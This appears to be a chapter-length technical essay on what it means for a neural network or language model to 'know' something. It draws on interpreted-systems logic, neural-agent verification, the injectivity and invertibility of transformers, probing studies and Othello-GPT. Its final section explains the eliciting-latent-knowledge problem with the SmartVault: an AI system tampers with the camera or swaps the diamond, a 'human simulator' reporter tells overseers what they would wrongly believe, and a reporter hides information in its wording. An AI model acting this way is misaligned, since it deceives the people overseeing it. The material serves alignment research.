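With a message protocol, the rules of the two processes and of the line between them generate the runs. A trained network's weights determine what it does with any input, but not which inputs it will get or what will be true when it gets them. The runs are therefore the hardest of the analyst's three choices to make for a trained network. The obvious candidates are the training set, every possible input, and the inputs the network receives in use.

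*The training set* is the only one of these that anyone can list in full. Suppose the examples for the staircase leave out the input with both switches up. A simpler network that outputs h₁ and ignores h₂ fits the other three perfectly. If the system consists of these three runs, the network's output knows whether the lamp is lit. If the analyst adds the input (1, 1), for which the output is 1 although the lamp is dark, the output no longer knows that the lamp is lit, even on the training examples where it is. The training set can also make knowledge far too easy to obtain. If someone labels a set of photographs by tossing a coin and trains a network until it has memorised the labels, the network knows every label in that system.

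Considering *every possible input* works for exclusive-or, which has four inputs, each with a right answer. But a small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms, nearly all of them noise, and the analyst would have to decide whether "this is a picture of a cat" is true of each one. Even a complete list of inputs isn't a list of runs, because a run also includes the world outside the network. The dead bulb, for example, was not in any of the four inputs. Likewise, a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a very good print of a cat may be identical pixel for pixel, and then no layer of any network knows whether a cat was in front of the camera.

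Users care about *deployment*, the runs that occur when people use the network, but nobody can list those runs in advance. K covers all points with the same local state, including future ones, so a single mistake in that state next year would mean that the network does not know the label today. A test can miss such mistakes. If a network errs once in a thousand times, a test on a thousand random inputs has about a 37 per cent chance of finding no error. A larger test can support a claim about probability, provided the inputs in use come from the same source as those in the test, but no finite test of this kind establishes K.

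Moses describes a similar problem with ordinary computers. Four computers in a row hold the numbers 75, 100, 80 and 90, and the first computer has to print the largest. If it has received all four numbers and knows that there are only four computers, it knows that the answer is 100. If the system includes runs with a fifth computer that might hold 200, it does not know this, even though it has received the same messages. An engineer can settle the question by counting the computers or writing the limit into the specification. For a trained classifier, the corresponding limit would be a description of the inputs it will receive, and people use training where they cannot write such a description.

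### Neural agents and what verifiers prove about them

*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020), by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues at Imperial College London, combined interpreted systems with neural networks in what it called *neural interpreted systems*. An agent's local state in such a system consists of a private part and a percept. A neural network calculates the percept from the environment, and ordinary program logic chooses the action. The analyst writes down the rules by which the environment changes, the set of initial states, and a labelling that specifies which basic propositions are true in each global state, so the model has everything the definition of K requires.

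Their test case was a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. Every second, networks on board send each pilot an advisory, and the pilot responds with an acceleration. The pilot's private state is the aircraft's climb rate, and the percept is the latest advisory. A typical property is that one pilot has a strategy that keeps the two aircraft safe from collision k steps from now.

To check such a property, the verifier translates the networks into inequalities. Take the unit h₂ of the staircase network, with inputs anywhere between 0 and 1. The sum z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 then lies between −1 and 1. With an extra variable δ that must be 0 or 1, the equation h₂ = ReLU(z) becomes

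h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z, h₂ ≤ δ, h₂ ≤ z + 1 − δ.

If δ is 1, these inequalities force h₂ to equal z, and if δ is 0, they force it to be 0. A solver looks for values that satisfy all the inequalities and break the desired property. If there are none, the property holds for infinitely many inputs at once. For the staircase network with its original cutoff of 0.5, a solver could prove this way that the decision is always right if each sensor is off by no more than 0.25.

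The computation needed for this kind of search grows quickly. Deciding whether a single ReLU network can produce an output in a given range is already NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, prove that without a limit on the number of steps the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always tell whether a neural agent and its environment will ever reach a given kind of state. They therefore restrict themselves to properties about a fixed number of steps. For these the problem is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It also lies in coNEXPTIME, which roughly means that when a property fails, a computer given the right evidence can confirm the failure in exponential time. The group found the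 same two bounds for the strategic properties of the aircraft.

The 2021 paper reports tests of its method on a version of the aircraft problem and on Frozen Lake, a toy world in which an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. The grid in the paper's worked example has nine tiles, and the agent may slide to the left or right of the direction it chose. The agent has no memory, and its network receives the state of the environment directly. Under K, the network's input layer would therefore know every fact about the present state, such as which tile the agent is on, and would lack only knowledge of the past and of where the agent will slide next.

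Kouvaros (2023), in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, reports faster growth in the size of networks that can be verified on their own, without an environment that changes over time. In four years the group's tool VENUS went from verifying networks with a few thousand nodes to networks with millions, including Boeing systems that detect objects and assist with landing. Kouvaros still calls scalability the main challenge, and finds it more severe when a network acts in a loop with its environment.

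The specification languages in which the group states properties of its neural agents have operators for time and for what agents can bring about, but none has an operator for knowledge. Kouvaros describes methods that check properties about both time and knowledge for hand-programmed agents, even for swarms with any number of robots, so the researchers did not overlook knowledge.

The successor papers deal more with time. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) covers systems of several agents whose networks have a memory, and it allows properties with no time limit, such as "the agent will reach its target and then stay there". Checking such properties is undecidable in general, but for some systems the method can find a proof, for instance by finding a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. In tests on standard reinforcement-learning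 environments, it was up to ten times faster than earlier methods on properties with a time limit. An agent's memory, which the paper calls its hidden state, would be the natural local state for K, but the basic propositions in the paper's language concern only the environment. Hosseini and colleagues explain that they are not interested in reasoning about the agents' hidden states, although including them would be trivial.

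If the specification language could refer to hidden states, it would already capture a good deal of knowledge. It could then express the property "always, if the hidden state is s, then φ", which holds exactly when an agent in hidden state s knows φ. The knowledge of preconditions principle gives another way to verify knowledge. If a verifier proves that an agent performs an action only when φ is true, and the agent's state determines its actions, then the agent knows φ whenever it performs the action. For the staircase network with sensors off by at most 0.25, the solver's proof would therefore also show that the network, judged by its decision alone, knows whether the lamp is lit, provided the bulb always works, as the model assumes. Statements such as "the agent will eventually find out whether φ" are harder to verify, because a verifier would have to compare each run with all the other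 runs that leave the agent in the same state. The properties in these papers do not require that comparison.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (July 2026) does have knowledge operators. It defines what cooperating AI agents know, and what is common knowledge among them, using only the diagram of which agents observe which others. The definitions don't depend on the weights of the networks inside the agents, so an analyst can calculate which agents are in a position to know something before choosing the models. But replacing one of the models with a much worse one would not change what the agents know in this sense.

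## The hidden states of a language model

A language model is a classifier with a very large number of classes, one for each *token* (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. It takes a text, the *prompt*, split into tokens, and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a longer answer, it adds one chosen token to the prompt and repeats the process. Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token in the prompt into a list of numbers, marks the token's position in the text, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list at one position after one layer is a *hidden state*.

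Each layer begins with *attention*, which adds information to each position's hidden state from that position and all earlier ones, with weights that depend on the hidden states. A small feedforward network then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the model calculates its probabilities for the next token from the hidden state at the last position.

### One position and a whole layer

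Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", with one token per word, and the process is the last position. Before the first layer, its state depends only on the token "is" and its position in the prompt. The state would be the same for "The capital of Peru is", so the position does not know which country the prompt names. Attention can bring in information from the fourth position, after which the states for the two prompts may differ. A single position can therefore gain knowledge from one layer to the next, which was impossible in the staircase network. A position never gains knowledge from later positions, so the state at "France" is the same whether the next word is "is" or "was".

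Attention doesn't always bring in enough information from earlier tokens. Suppose a model had one layer, did not encode token positions, and gave equal weight to every token. The last position would then be in the same state for "Ann paid Bob today" and "Bob paid Ann today", so it would not know who paid.

If the local state is a whole layer, meaning the hidden states at all positions together, the argument about feedforward layers applies, and knowledge can only stay the same or shrink from one layer to the next.

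### Different prompts, different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, any two different prompts give a transformer different states at the last position after the last layer. A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. Researchers had often assumed that hidden states lose part of the prompt, because transformers contain many operations that can merge inputs.

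A single unit with two inputs shows why this is plausible. The staircase network's hidden units added x₁ and x₂ with equal weights, so (0, 1) and (1, 0) gave the same sum. With weights w₁ and w₂, the four inputs give 0, w₂, w₁ and w₁ + w₂. Two of these are equal only if w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0, w₁ = w₂ or w₁ = −w₂. Each condition is a line in the plane of possible weight pairs, and a pair drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of lying on any of the four lines. A random weighted sum therefore gives the four inputs different values with probability one.

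The proof for transformers has the same structure. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a very smooth (*real-analytic*) function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a line in a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues show that it is not zero everywhere by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final states. For example, if the prompts first differ at an earlier token, the constructed weights make the last position attend almost entirely to that token. Vocabulary and prompt length are limited, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the weights that give any pair the same final state still form a set with no volume. Random starting weights therefore fall outside this set with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a step of gradient descent, the usual training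 method, cannot move a region of weights with volume into a set with none, so the result holds after any finite number of training steps.

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU of the staircase network. Nikolaou and colleagues found smooth functions in all 18 families of language models they checked. The other assumptions are mild: random starting weights from a continuous distribution, at least one attention unit per layer, hidden states of at least four numbers, and training steps of limited size. Someone can still build a model that merges prompts, for instance by giving two tokens the same list of numbers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to the last position at each layer and to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, but not to training that clips the updates or uses low-precision numbers.

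Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six real models. They compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none. The closest two states in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth. In another test they took ten prompts with very similar states, added every possible next token to each, and compared 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. They also put 10,000 different passages from Wikipedia in front of the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The next token was "dog" each time, but the states all differed, so the state preserves differences that can't be seen in the output.

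Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm SIPIT recovers the prompt from the hidden states at all positions of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one produces that state. It then does the same for the second token, and so on. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt needs at most 640,000 trials, although there are about 10⁹⁰ possible prompts of that length. On the small model GPT-2, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) concludes that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states is in effect handling a copy of the user's text. The state at the last position alone also determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left efficient recovery from that state to future work.

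### Everything the prompt settles

For a model with fixed weights, the theorem implies that the last position knows whether φ exactly when the prompt *settles* φ, meaning that φ has the same truth value at every point with that prompt. The runs can contain any prompts up to the length limit, together with whatever the analyst wants to include about the rest of the world. The result follows because the last position's state is a function of the prompt and different prompts give different states, so two points have the same state exactly when they have the same prompt.

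The weights do not appear in this conclusion. If the prompt contains RSA-896, a number no one is known to have factored, the hidden state knows its factors under this definition. If the prompt contains a computer program and its input, the state knows whether the program will ever stop, although no algorithm can decide this for every program. If the prompt is a Finnish sentence, the state knows whether it is grammatical. This holds after the first layer as well as the last, even when the model's answer is wrong. The state does not know facts that the prompt leaves open, such as whether the person typing is telling the truth.

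The first half of the theorem covers untrained networks. A transformer with random weights therefore knows, in the sense of K, exactly what the trained model knows about its prompts, even though its output is gibberish. Unlike the staircase network, the transformer loses no knowledge on the way to its last layer.

### Rounding

The theorem assumes that the numbers in a hidden state have unlimited digits, but computers round them. A hidden state in the open model OLMo 3 32B has 5,120 numbers. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) ran the model with 16 bits per number in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, so each hidden state had 81,920 bits. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, specifying a 5,000-token prompt takes about 83,000 bits. There are therefore more such prompts than hidden states, and some prompts must share one. A shared hidden state at the last position doesn't count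 as knowing any proposition that is true of one of the prompts that share it and false of another.

This repair is smaller than it looks, because nearly all prompts of 5,000 tokens are random strings that nobody would type, and an analyst who leaves them out may have no collisions left. If the local state is the whole layer, it consists of 5,000 hidden states and has more than enough possible values to give each prompt its own. In experiments, Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states instead and found no collisions at 8 bits and a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

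*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that the components of a transformer map some different inputs to the same output when the inputs are arbitrary lists of numbers. Language models are invertible only on inputs made of real tokens. This is enough for the result, because K covers only points in the system.

### Probes and the information they find

Researchers who studied networks with probes had met the same difficulty some years earlier. They would train a probe on hidden states to predict, say, whether each word is a noun or a verb, and if it succeeded, they inferred that the network represents parts of speech. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's success was due to the probe itself rather than the hidden states. Other researchers had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and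 Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on more than their materials.

Their *control task* gives words random labels, which the network cannot represent, and trains the same kind of probe on them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 95 per cent on random labels, its accuracy on parts of speech is little evidence that the network represents them. In part-of-speech experiments, linear probes (weighted sums followed by a choice) were more selective than probes with a hidden layer, at similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the answer to this problem.

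In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) rejected the distinction between a probe that learns the task and a probe that reveals linguistic structure. They defined probing as estimating the mutual information between hidden states and a linguistic property. They argued that the two kinds of probe are the same under this definition, so a researcher should always use the best probe available. They concluded that probing may not be well grounded at all.

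Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this earlier work assumed a network that gives different inputs different hidden states. Under that assumption, the hidden state carries exactly as much information about any property of a sentence as the sentence does. If half the sentences in a collection are questions, the hidden state of every such network, trained or not, carries one bit about whether the sentence is a question. Mutual information therefore gives all these networks the same score, as K does.

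Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes computation into account. Their example resembles that of the RSA eavesdropper: an opponent's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans. The analyst chooses a family V of predictors, for instance all linear probes. The information in Z about Y that is usable by V is

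I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for the best predictor in V when it doesn't see Z, and H_V(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains when it does. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z) is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose the staircase network's four inputs are equally likely, and let V be the linear probes. The best linear probe on x₁ and x₂ gives exclusive-or a probability of one half on every input, so the usable information is zero. On the hidden layer, h₁ − 2h₂ separates the two answers, so the usable information is one bit. Under K the hidden layer knows less than the input, but it contains more information that a linear probe can use. Usable information can rise from layer to layer and during training, as a measure of learning should.

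The drawback is that the analyst must choose V, much as an analyst who uses algorithmic knowledge must choose the algorithm. Anyone who adds a reporter, a component that answers questions from a model's internal state, makes the same choice. The disagreement was still unresolved six years later. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that a restricted probe may miss information that is present but hard to extract, and distinguishes the amount of information from the ease of extracting it.

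### A model that plays Othello

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The transcripts list only the squares where the players put their discs. The model had to predict a legal next move without the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

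Memorisation cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves. On games that began with that move, its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to tell from a hidden state whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" is wrong about 47 per cent of the time. The table gives the probes' error rates, in per cent, at three of the eight layers.

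| Probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | untrained | 26.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 |
| Linear | trained | 21.9 | 20.6 | 22.2 |
| With a hidden layer | untrained | 25.5 | 25.8 | 26.2 |
| With a hidden layer | trained | 11.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

K does not account for the differences in this table. The list of moves determines the colour of every square, so any network that keeps the list knows the whole board, whether or not it has been trained. The trained and untrained networks differ little under a linear probe but clearly under a probe with a hidden layer. The difference would vanish again with an even stronger probe, which could recover the moves from the untrained network's state and replay the game without error. Li and colleagues remark that the program for replaying a game is straightforward to write. The effect of training therefore shows up only with probes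 that are strong enough to read the board from the trained network's state but too weak to compute it from the moves.

A linear probe may also fail because of the labels it has to predict. Suppose a network stores whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, in a form that a linear probe can read. To predict whether a disc is black or white, the probe would have to combine this with whose turn it is. That combination is an exclusive-or, which a linear probe cannot compute from the two separate facts, so it could fail to predict colour even though it can predict ownership.

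Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses what the probe finds. They adjusted the hidden states until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. Across 1,000 positions, the network's predicted moves then averaged 0.12 errors against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that can't arise in legal play. This is much better evidence that the network represents the board than K provides, since random weights would be unlikely to turn an altered state into the right set of legal moves.

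Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. It reports that the models' internal features could be matched to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and that the features were similar across models.

### Untrained networks as a control

Since then, comparisons with untrained networks have cast doubt on several probing results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity with the standard analysis. The paper compares probes on a trained network with probes on 100 copies that have random weights.

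Every trained layer of the language model BERT did far better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. A third test used a small model, Pythia, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token lists accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to 38 per cent, and trained layers ended clearly above the random ones. The paper recommends reporting how far a trained network exceeds its random copies, since much of the raw score is already available from the input.

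The problem also occurs outside text. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules and an untrained copy of it, using 32,054 molecules. Probes for how drug-like a molecule is scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained copy. Only the trained network can design good molecules, so the paper concludes that these probes don't detect what training achieved.

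Probes can even score well before the model is trained because of how the test is built. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports probe scores of 0.86 to 0.89 at the first training step on tasks that involve comparing numbers. The probe probably learns a value for each number from its token and can reuse it because the same numbers occur in its training and test examples.

Rubin and colleagues tracked a probe and a model's own answers through training. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a large vector to the hidden states of one of them, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. Random guessing would be correct 11.1 per cent of the time.

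| Stage of training | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Before any training the probe already scored 37.2 per cent, so a very simple algorithm could find the answer in the model's hidden states long before the model could answer the question. An analyst would therefore date the model's knowledge to very early in training using a linear probe, but to late in training using the model's answers. The model's score also depended on the layer at which the vector was added. When it was added at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the base model got only 37.7 per cent right, so one poor score doesn't show that a model lacks the ability.

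### The capital of France

The propositions so far were all about the prompt or how the model processes it. People also say that a language model knows facts about the world, such as that Paris is the capital of France. K goes wrong for these facts too, but in a different way, and the derivation is again short.

If the analyst varies only the prompt, Paris is the capital of France at every point of the system. Under the interpreted-systems definition, every process knows any fact that is true at every point. The language model therefore knows that Paris is the capital, but so do a thermometer and the same model with random weights.

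To allow for ignorance, the analyst has to add runs in which the capital of France is another city, such as Lyon. If the model has the same weights and receives the same inputs in those runs, it is in the same states whichever city is the capital. It therefore never knows that the capital is Paris, even though it always answers "Paris".

Ascribing knowledge to the model becomes reasonable only if the runs include its training. In the runs where Lyon is the capital, people write different books and web pages, and training the model on them produces different weights. This assumes that the local state includes the weights and that the random starting weights are the same in every run.

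| What differs between runs | Trained model | Untrained model | Thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt | knows | knows | knows |
| The capital as well | does not know | does not know | does not know |
| The capital, the training text and the trained weights | knows | does not know | does not know |

In the last row, the trained weights occur only in runs where Paris is the capital. The untrained model has the same starting weights whether or not Paris is the capital, so it does not know that it is. To credit a network with a learned fact, the analyst therefore has to specify how the world could have been different and what the network would then have learned. The list of nights did this for the thermometer, but a language model requires a theory of what each person would have written if the facts had been different.

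Even this version counts too much as knowledge. If the training text mentions the capital once, in one document among billions, the weights will generally differ slightly from what they would have been. K then counts the fact as known, even if the model could never produce it. By the same definition, a hard drive that contains the training text knows the fact too. If the drive also holds the starting weights and the training program, it knows everything the trained weights know, because the trained weights are a function of what is on the drive.

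This version also depends heavily on which runs the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst adds a run in which Lyon is the capital but every author wrongly writes Paris. The weights are then the same as in the actual run, so the model no longer knows that Paris is the capital. Something similar happens if the starting weights can take any value, because they could by chance equal the trained weights in a run where Lyon is the capital and training hasn't begun. The chance of this is practically zero, but K doesn't depend on probability. The analyst has to exclude such runs by assumption, as with Fred's borrowed card, or use probabilities instead.

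### Two definitions made for language models

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) ask whether GPT-4 truly knows that the Earth is round. They formalise versions of the standard philosophical definitions of knowledge for language models, and argue that research on these models uses "knowledge" in ways that fit the definitions poorly. They also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about which definition they prefer and whether a language model can know anything, and suggest how to test for knowledge under the most relevant definitions.

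*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues for a single notion, the philosopher Martin Davies's *tacit knowledge*, which a system can have without storing an explicit rule. Davies set three conditions for it (semantic description, syntactic structure and causal systematicity) and denied that neural networks could meet them. The paper argues that some architectural features of large language models do meet them. On this account, a model knows that Paris is the capital of France if it has an internal representation of that fact that plays a causal role in its behaviour. Causal systematicity requires, roughly, that the same internal state underlies all the outputs that depend on the fact, so changing that state should change the answers to both "What is the capital of France?" and "Which country has Paris as its capital?"

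Fierro and colleagues allow several definitions, each with its own test, while the tacit-knowledge account includes a specific claim about what is inside the model. Either approach will usually distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. Neither needs runs in which Lyon is the capital of France, but the causal condition does need runs in which someone changes the model's internal state and keeps everything else the same. Li and colleagues produced such runs for Othello-GPT, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly treats that model as a convincing example of an internal model of something external.

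Evidence from interventions, however, has the same weakness as evidence from probes. Sutter and colleagues studied a method that tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher chooses a map from hidden states to the algorithm's variables, replaces the part of the state that stands for one variable with its value from another input, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. They prove that if the map may be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm that solves the same task, under fairly weak assumptions that include no layer mapping two different inputs to the same state.

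Their experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With a complicated map, language models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm perfectly, although they could not do the task. As training went on, simpler maps were enough, and a linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, so the complexity of the map needed does reflect training. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and conclude that researchers can learn nothing from the method without an assumption about how networks encode information.

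## A video predictor whose camera can be tampered with

Researchers can check a probe of Othello-GPT because a short program can replay the game and produce the right board. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) arises where nobody can produce the right answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a model that predicts what a camera will show. The model may have worked out that the camera no longer shows what is happening, and the people who rely on its predictions need a way to find that out.

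### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the machinery, so an AI system does it. One part of this system, the *predictor*, takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video that will follow. A search program tries many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to human judges.

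A powerful enough search may find action sequences that lose the diamond but make the video look good, for example by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own system.

If the predictor correctly predicts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, its calculations must take the tampering into account somewhere. Their alternative is therefore to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train a reporter is on situations simple enough that people are sure of the answers, in the hope that it also answers correctly in situations people don't understand.

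Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms and reads off the answer. If the predictor records what is at each position in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is in the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the action sequence to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes.

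### What counts as knowing in the 2021 report

Christiano and colleagues "don't pretend to have a formal definition" of knowledge and say that, for now, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They think the work can go on without a definition because every training method they have considered fails in some case where nobody would seriously doubt that the model knew the right answer.

They do list signs that together make a strong case that the model knows the diamond is gone, even though it answers that the diamond is on the pedestal. The question has to be about something concrete in the world, and the right and wrong answers have to be very different. The diamond's location must have observable effects that people roughly understand, and the model must understand how people talk about such things. The location must also affect the model's *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces.

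The last two signs concern the model's computation. Some feature of it must be robustly correlated with the diamond's location, and this correlation must partly cause the model's lower loss. In the particular case, the same feature must also make the model's prediction fit the actual world, where the diamond is gone, much better than it would fit a world where the diamond was still there. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that any of these signs is necessary for knowledge.

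State-based knowledge, K, includes only a strict version of the correlation. It has no conditions about language, loss or causes.

### Guard, loop and idle

A vault with three possible actions is enough to compare K with what Christiano and colleagues want. Suppose a thief comes every night. The vault can *guard* the diamond by locking the thief out, *loop* an old recording into the camera while the thief takes the diamond, or stay *idle*. The system has one run for each action, and only the points at the end of the night matter.

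| Action | Diamond | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | on the pedestal | shows the diamond |
| Loop | gone | shows the diamond |
| Idle | gone | shows an empty pedestal |

Someone who sees only the video is in the same state after guard and after loop, so after guard she does not know that the diamond is on the pedestal, although it is. After idle she knows that it is gone.

The predictor receives the action as an input. If its state records which action it received, it is in a different state in each run, so it knows in every run whether the diamond is there. Because guard and loop lead to the same video, a predictor could merge the two in its later layers and still predict every video perfectly, though a transformer with the action in its prompt will almost never do so. The knowledge also depends on the list of runs, as the thermometer's did. If we added a night on which the thief gets past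 the locks and leaves a glass copy, the predictor would no longer know after guard whether the diamond is there.

In the 2021 report, the people who label the training data see the action sequence as well as the video. If a labeller's local state includes the sequence, she is in a different state in each run too, so under K she knows whether the diamond is there. But the sequence may be thousands of commands to motors and memory chips that she can't interpret, so she relies on the video and concludes that the diamond is safe. Under K, she and the predictor have the same knowledge about the diamond, so K does not capture the gap between them that ELK is about. The eavesdropper who held an RSA message but could not decrypt it was in the same position as the labeller.

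An analyst could leave the action sequence out of the labeller's local state. The labeller would then lack the knowledge, as she should, but for the wrong reason, since it would follow that showing her the sequence solves the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between lacking data and being unable to interpret it with two examples. Astronomers had inferred that Neptune existed, but none had observed it until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in 1846. A drone's operator, by contrast, may receive every laser measurement the drone makes and still be unable to tell from the numbers what is around it.

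### Two reporters for one state

People can be sure of the answer after guard and idle, which are simple. Loop is too complicated for them to follow, so it isn't in the training data.

| Action | In the training data | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Idle | yes | "No" | "No" |
| Loop | no | "No" | "Yes" |

Both reporters are functions of the predictor's state. Of the eight ways to assign "Yes" or "No" to three states, only the direct translator and the human simulator fit the two training labels. If there were n unlabelled actions instead of one, 2ⁿ rules would fit the training data.

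The predictor knows at every point whether the diamond is there, so some function of its state is a reporter that always gives the right answer. K doesn't determine whether training will find that function or another one that fits the data.

Christiano and colleagues look for something that would make training prefer the direct translator, such as a penalty on slow or complicated reporters. The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for further ideas, received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. One idea in *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. The human simulator gives the same answers after guard and loop because the video is the same, so it should earn less reward than the direct translator. But a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among situations that fit the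 video. Its answers after guard and loop might then differ for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

Another proposal rewards a reporter if a second model finds its answers useful, for instance for guessing the predictor's state. The objection is that a reporter could pass on information through its choice of words. Suppose it says "The diamond is safe" after guard and "The diamond is quite safe" after loop. Under K, the second model then knows whether the diamond is there, but a person reading the answers would think it safe in both cases.

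Friedl and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. They describe an environment as a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and call a variable *latent* if the developers cannot observe it. A variable is *knowable* for an agent if, given any set of observations the agent can have with positive probability, one value of the variable has probability 1. Apart from cases of probability zero, this means that the agent knows the variable's value, in the sense of K, at every point. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable.

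Honest and truthful answers can differ. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a football referee trusts linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. When they are wrong, his call is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes and overrules their correct reports, so his calls are also honest but not truthful. The first referee lacked information and the second had a bad model of the world. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, honest and truthful answers coincide if the variable is knowable and the agent is capable enough.

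That suggests that developers could get honesty by rewarding true answers. The impossibility theorem shows when this can fail. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, and the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that perform equally well in training. Then training may produce an agent that says what the evaluator would say. In the vault, guard and idle are the training situations, loop is the one outside them, and the human simulator is the agent that the developers don't want. Training can produce the human simulator even though the diamond's presence is knowable to the predictor throughout. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in training is dishonest. A single confident "Yes" label on loop would have this effect.

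More labels help only with tampering that people can understand. Christiano and colleagues consider a person who operates the vault herself, tries to fool other people, and then reports what she did. If she labels loop "No", only the direct translator fits the labels on all three actions. But a stronger search may find a fourth action that no person understands, such as a pattern of memory accesses that corrupts the camera's data through a physical effect in its transistors. Two rules again fit the labels on guard, idle and loop, but they differ on the new action. The 2021 report then considers AI assistants that improve people's understanding, and people who adopt the best available model of the world, and finds a counterexample to each.

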